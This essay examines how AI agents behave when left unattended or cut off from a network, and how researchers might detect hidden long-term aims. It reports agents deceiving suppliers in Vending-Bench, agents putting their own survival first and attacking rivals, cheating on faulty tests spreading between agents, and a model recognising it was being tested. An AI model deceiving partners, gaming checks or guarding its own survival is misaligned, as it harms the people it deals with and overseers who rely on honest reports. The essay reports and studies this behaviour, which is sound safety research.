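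In seven of the 18 runs, the agent invented a project and carried it out. One agent, running OpenAI's o3, studied how ants find routes, devised a search algorithm that marks bad paths with a "negative pheromone," wrote a program to test it, and found four bugs by reviewing its own code. In four runs, the agents experimented on themselves. One of them incorrectly predicted the first thing it would do in the next round. In the other seven runs, the agents wrote philosophy about their own nature. GPT-5 and o3 chose projects every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 always chose philosophy.

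These are stable habits, but they don't amount to a long-term purpose. No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. But ten rounds is a short test, and the agents had few ways to show ambition. The instructions also described them as designed for "continuous exploration," which may have influenced what they did.

A newer and larger experiment is closer to a network cut, because nothing in the agents' surroundings changed unless they changed it. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, placed ten models, mostly small or older ones, in simulated public offices, such as a city office choosing among residents' budget proposals. Of their 2,400 runs, 1,800 had open-ended instructions such as "Do what you want." Each run lasted up to 50 turns.

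The agents opened the office's records in 97% of the open-ended runs. But in 80%, they wrote no files and continued until they reached the limit on turns or time. In about a third of these runs, the agent said it needed an instruction, though it had no tool for asking. Agents seldom tested the limits of their environment, and when they did, they mostly reasoned about blocked software. They did this more often in a nearly empty environment (0.87 times per run) than in the offices (0.34). A network cut also leaves an agent with less to work on, so good behavior in a busy office may not carry over to an isolated machine.

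Agents don't always behave so harmlessly. *OpenLife* (2026) cites a 2025 simulation by Masumori and Ikegami in which agents short of resources sometimes put their own survival ahead of their assigned tasks and attacked competitors. The simulation was about survival, which may have prompted this behavior, but an isolated agent might behave similarly if it found evidence on its own disks that people planned to shut it down.

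### Continuing an assigned task

An agent that loses its network connection partway through a task can continue without any hidden aim, because it still has its instructions. If its loop keeps running, it continues with whatever it can do offline. For example, an agent assigned to find faults in a company's software would keep looking for them in the copies it had.

Some programs also start work when nobody is there. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an overnight session that began because the user had been away for more than 30 minutes. The agent chose its own tasks from built-in routines for inspection and self-improvement. Its rules barred it from making payments, publishing or making destructive changes. If a network cut kept users away from an isolated machine, a similar routine could start there.

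An agent can also do harm that nobody asked for while pursuing an ordinary task. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a test of long unattended work, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. Under its instructions, only its final bank balance counts. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments as a written policy. In a version with competing machines, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its rivals, according to Vending Times (2026).

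A system cut off halfway through a harmful job can easily meet the first condition for postponement without having a secret purpose, as long as it can keep working towards the job's goal.

### A simulated year and a week-long task

The Vending-Bench results suggest that the best models can keep working towards a goal when left alone. In this benchmark, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate prices, and deal with late deliveries and refunds, and a full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. GPT-6 Astra led the September 2026 leaderboard with an average final balance of $15,515. Andon Labs found that the top models kept using their tools at a steady rate throughout the simulated year, with no sign of getting worse.

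A system that stays on course may still not do the job well, however. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times as much as GPT-6 Astra.

Agents have done worse with real customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each and no human help. All 15 lost money, and the figures in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* add up to 12 sales. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing and lost the least, an average of $89 per business. But many new businesses lose money in their first three days, and an isolated system wouldn't have customers to win over, so this is weak evidence about whether such a system would keep working towards a goal.

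METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest horizon measured by mid-January was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The next version, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours.

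METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length, the time horizon, is doubling every 3.6 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions, but that an individual model's horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

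According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a time horizon measures task difficulty, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A time horizon therefore doesn't limit how long an agent can run unattended. An agent might need only a day for a task that takes a person a week, so a month offline leaves time for many such tasks.

But a plan made of many such tasks could still fail. On tasks near the limit of GPT-5's ability, METR found that the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a newer model shows the same pattern and its plan needs ten tasks near its own limit, the chance that the plan includes no task it always fails is (2/3)^10, or about 2%. Retrying wouldn't help with those tasks. A plan made of easier tasks would be much more likely to succeed.

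Choosing such a plan takes judgment, which is still a weakness of AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. An agent with an assigned goal has less to decide than one that chooses its own, but it still has to notice when its approach isn't working.

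### How long work goes wrong

Long unattended work often fails because the agent loses track of what it has done. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* describes a test that limits the agent's working text to 69,000 tokens and automatically trims the rest. A run that produces 60 million tokens would fill that space about 870 times. The agent loses anything it didn't save in its notes, including the reasons for earlier decisions.

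Agents also repeat themselves. When Kozachek and Srivastava asked for one short summary, an agent running Llama 3.1 rewrote it for all 50 turns, while one running DeepSeek-V3 finished in three. In an open-ended run, a Mistral agent opened a file at turn 1 and was still rereading it at turn 50. An isolated system that did this for a month would be no better prepared.

Other systems drift away from the goal. Futurism describes an earlier trial in which one agent ran a vending kiosk in a newspaper's office and another acted as its chief executive. They started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Futurism also reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at running a simulated vending machine just over six months later.

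A more capable model can get distracted in other ways. The Chinese outlet 新智元 (2026) reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* that Claude Fable 5.2 suspected throughout its simulated year that it was being tested, and recalled details from the paper describing the test. When a supplier went out of business, it suspected a setup. It placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and finished 12th.

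These failures make a long harmful plan less likely to succeed, but drift can also turn a harmless task into a harmful one. That may be more likely when agents work in groups.

### How cheating spreads between agents

A large isolated site could run thousands of agents that read one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating spreads in such groups, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The rules forbade writing code just to pass the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' programs, usually with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted each one.

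| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the check had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected | 34% |

Honest agents could limit the spread of a cheat if they warned the others before the automatic check accepted it. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the check had already accepted it. A later note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. People outside can't send such corrections to a group that is cut off, so a faulty check could set the standard for the whole group.

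The result may not apply to all models. About 80% of the agents ran one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. The effect is harder to measure in real incidents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents in one group that picked up bad behavior from others may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

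The habit of cheating also didn't always last. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread to 30% of agents on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second. An isolated system that often restarts from its notes might therefore lose the habit, unless its agents kept reading a record of the old cheats.

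These agents cheated to pass their current test. They didn't form a shared goal or prepare for a later date, so the study shows how a group can stop following its rules but doesn't show how it might acquire a purpose. Cheating could even hold back a system trying to improve itself, because its agents would save programs that passed the tests but didn't work.

The greater danger is that the system might train on those programs. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training went on to misbehave on unrelated tasks. Vaid considers it an open question whether accepted cheats in a shared memory or training set would cause lasting harm of this kind.

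### What quiet behavior proves

The experiments may mean that today's systems have no settled long-term purpose to pursue while they wait. Without a task, they follow habits from training, read files or state that they need instructions. If they have no such purpose, responders should worry mainly about what people assigned the system to do and any bad habits its agents have picked up from one another.

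The other reading is that more capable systems may have such a purpose and, as MIRI argues, would have good reason to hide it until they could act safely. Most of the models tested without a task are well behind today's best. Claude Fable 5.2's suspicions show that a newer model can recognize a test, so it might behave differently when it thinks nobody is watching.

Quiet behavior is weaker evidence that a system has no hidden aim if the system could hide one well. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has a hidden aim, and that a system without one would have a 99% chance of staying quiet for a month. If a system with a hidden aim would have a 50% chance of staying quiet that long, a quiet month lowers the chance of a hidden aim to about 5%. If it would have a 95% chance, a quiet month lowers the chance of a hidden aim only to 9.6%.

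I think the first reading fits the current evidence better, but we can infer little from that evidence about the most capable systems. The second reading can explain quiet behavior and misbehavior equally well, so it is useful only if it predicts something that researchers could fail to find.

An aim that lasts for weeks has to be stored in the weights or in saved notes. If it is in the weights, it should reappear in fresh copies that have no notes. Researchers could test this by starting many such copies in different situations and checking whether they keep working toward the same goal, even though nobody assigned it.

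Researchers could also isolate two groups of copies without giving them a task, telling one group that its connection will return on Friday and the other that its machines will be wiped that day. A system with no purpose to serve after Friday would have little reason to prepare for reconnection, whichever group it was in. If only the first group saved plans for getting around its operators, that would be strong evidence of a lasting aim. A careful system might avoid writing anything suspicious, but it would then lose its plans whenever its working text was trimmed, unless it could disguise them as ordinary notes.

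A system that suspected it was being tested could behave the same way in both groups, so researchers also need evidence that doesn't depend on behavior. Vaid trained a probe, a simple detector that reads internal activations, to measure how far one small model treated cheating as permitted. The scale ran from 0 for working alone to 1 for explicit permission. Agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35.

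A probe for hidden long-term aims would be harder to build, because researchers would need examples of models that have them. They could train some models to have such an aim and others not to, then check whether the probe could tell them apart. If it worked reliably on kinds of models and aims that weren't used to build it, finding nothing in an isolated system would be much better evidence that the system had no such aim than a month without unusual activity.
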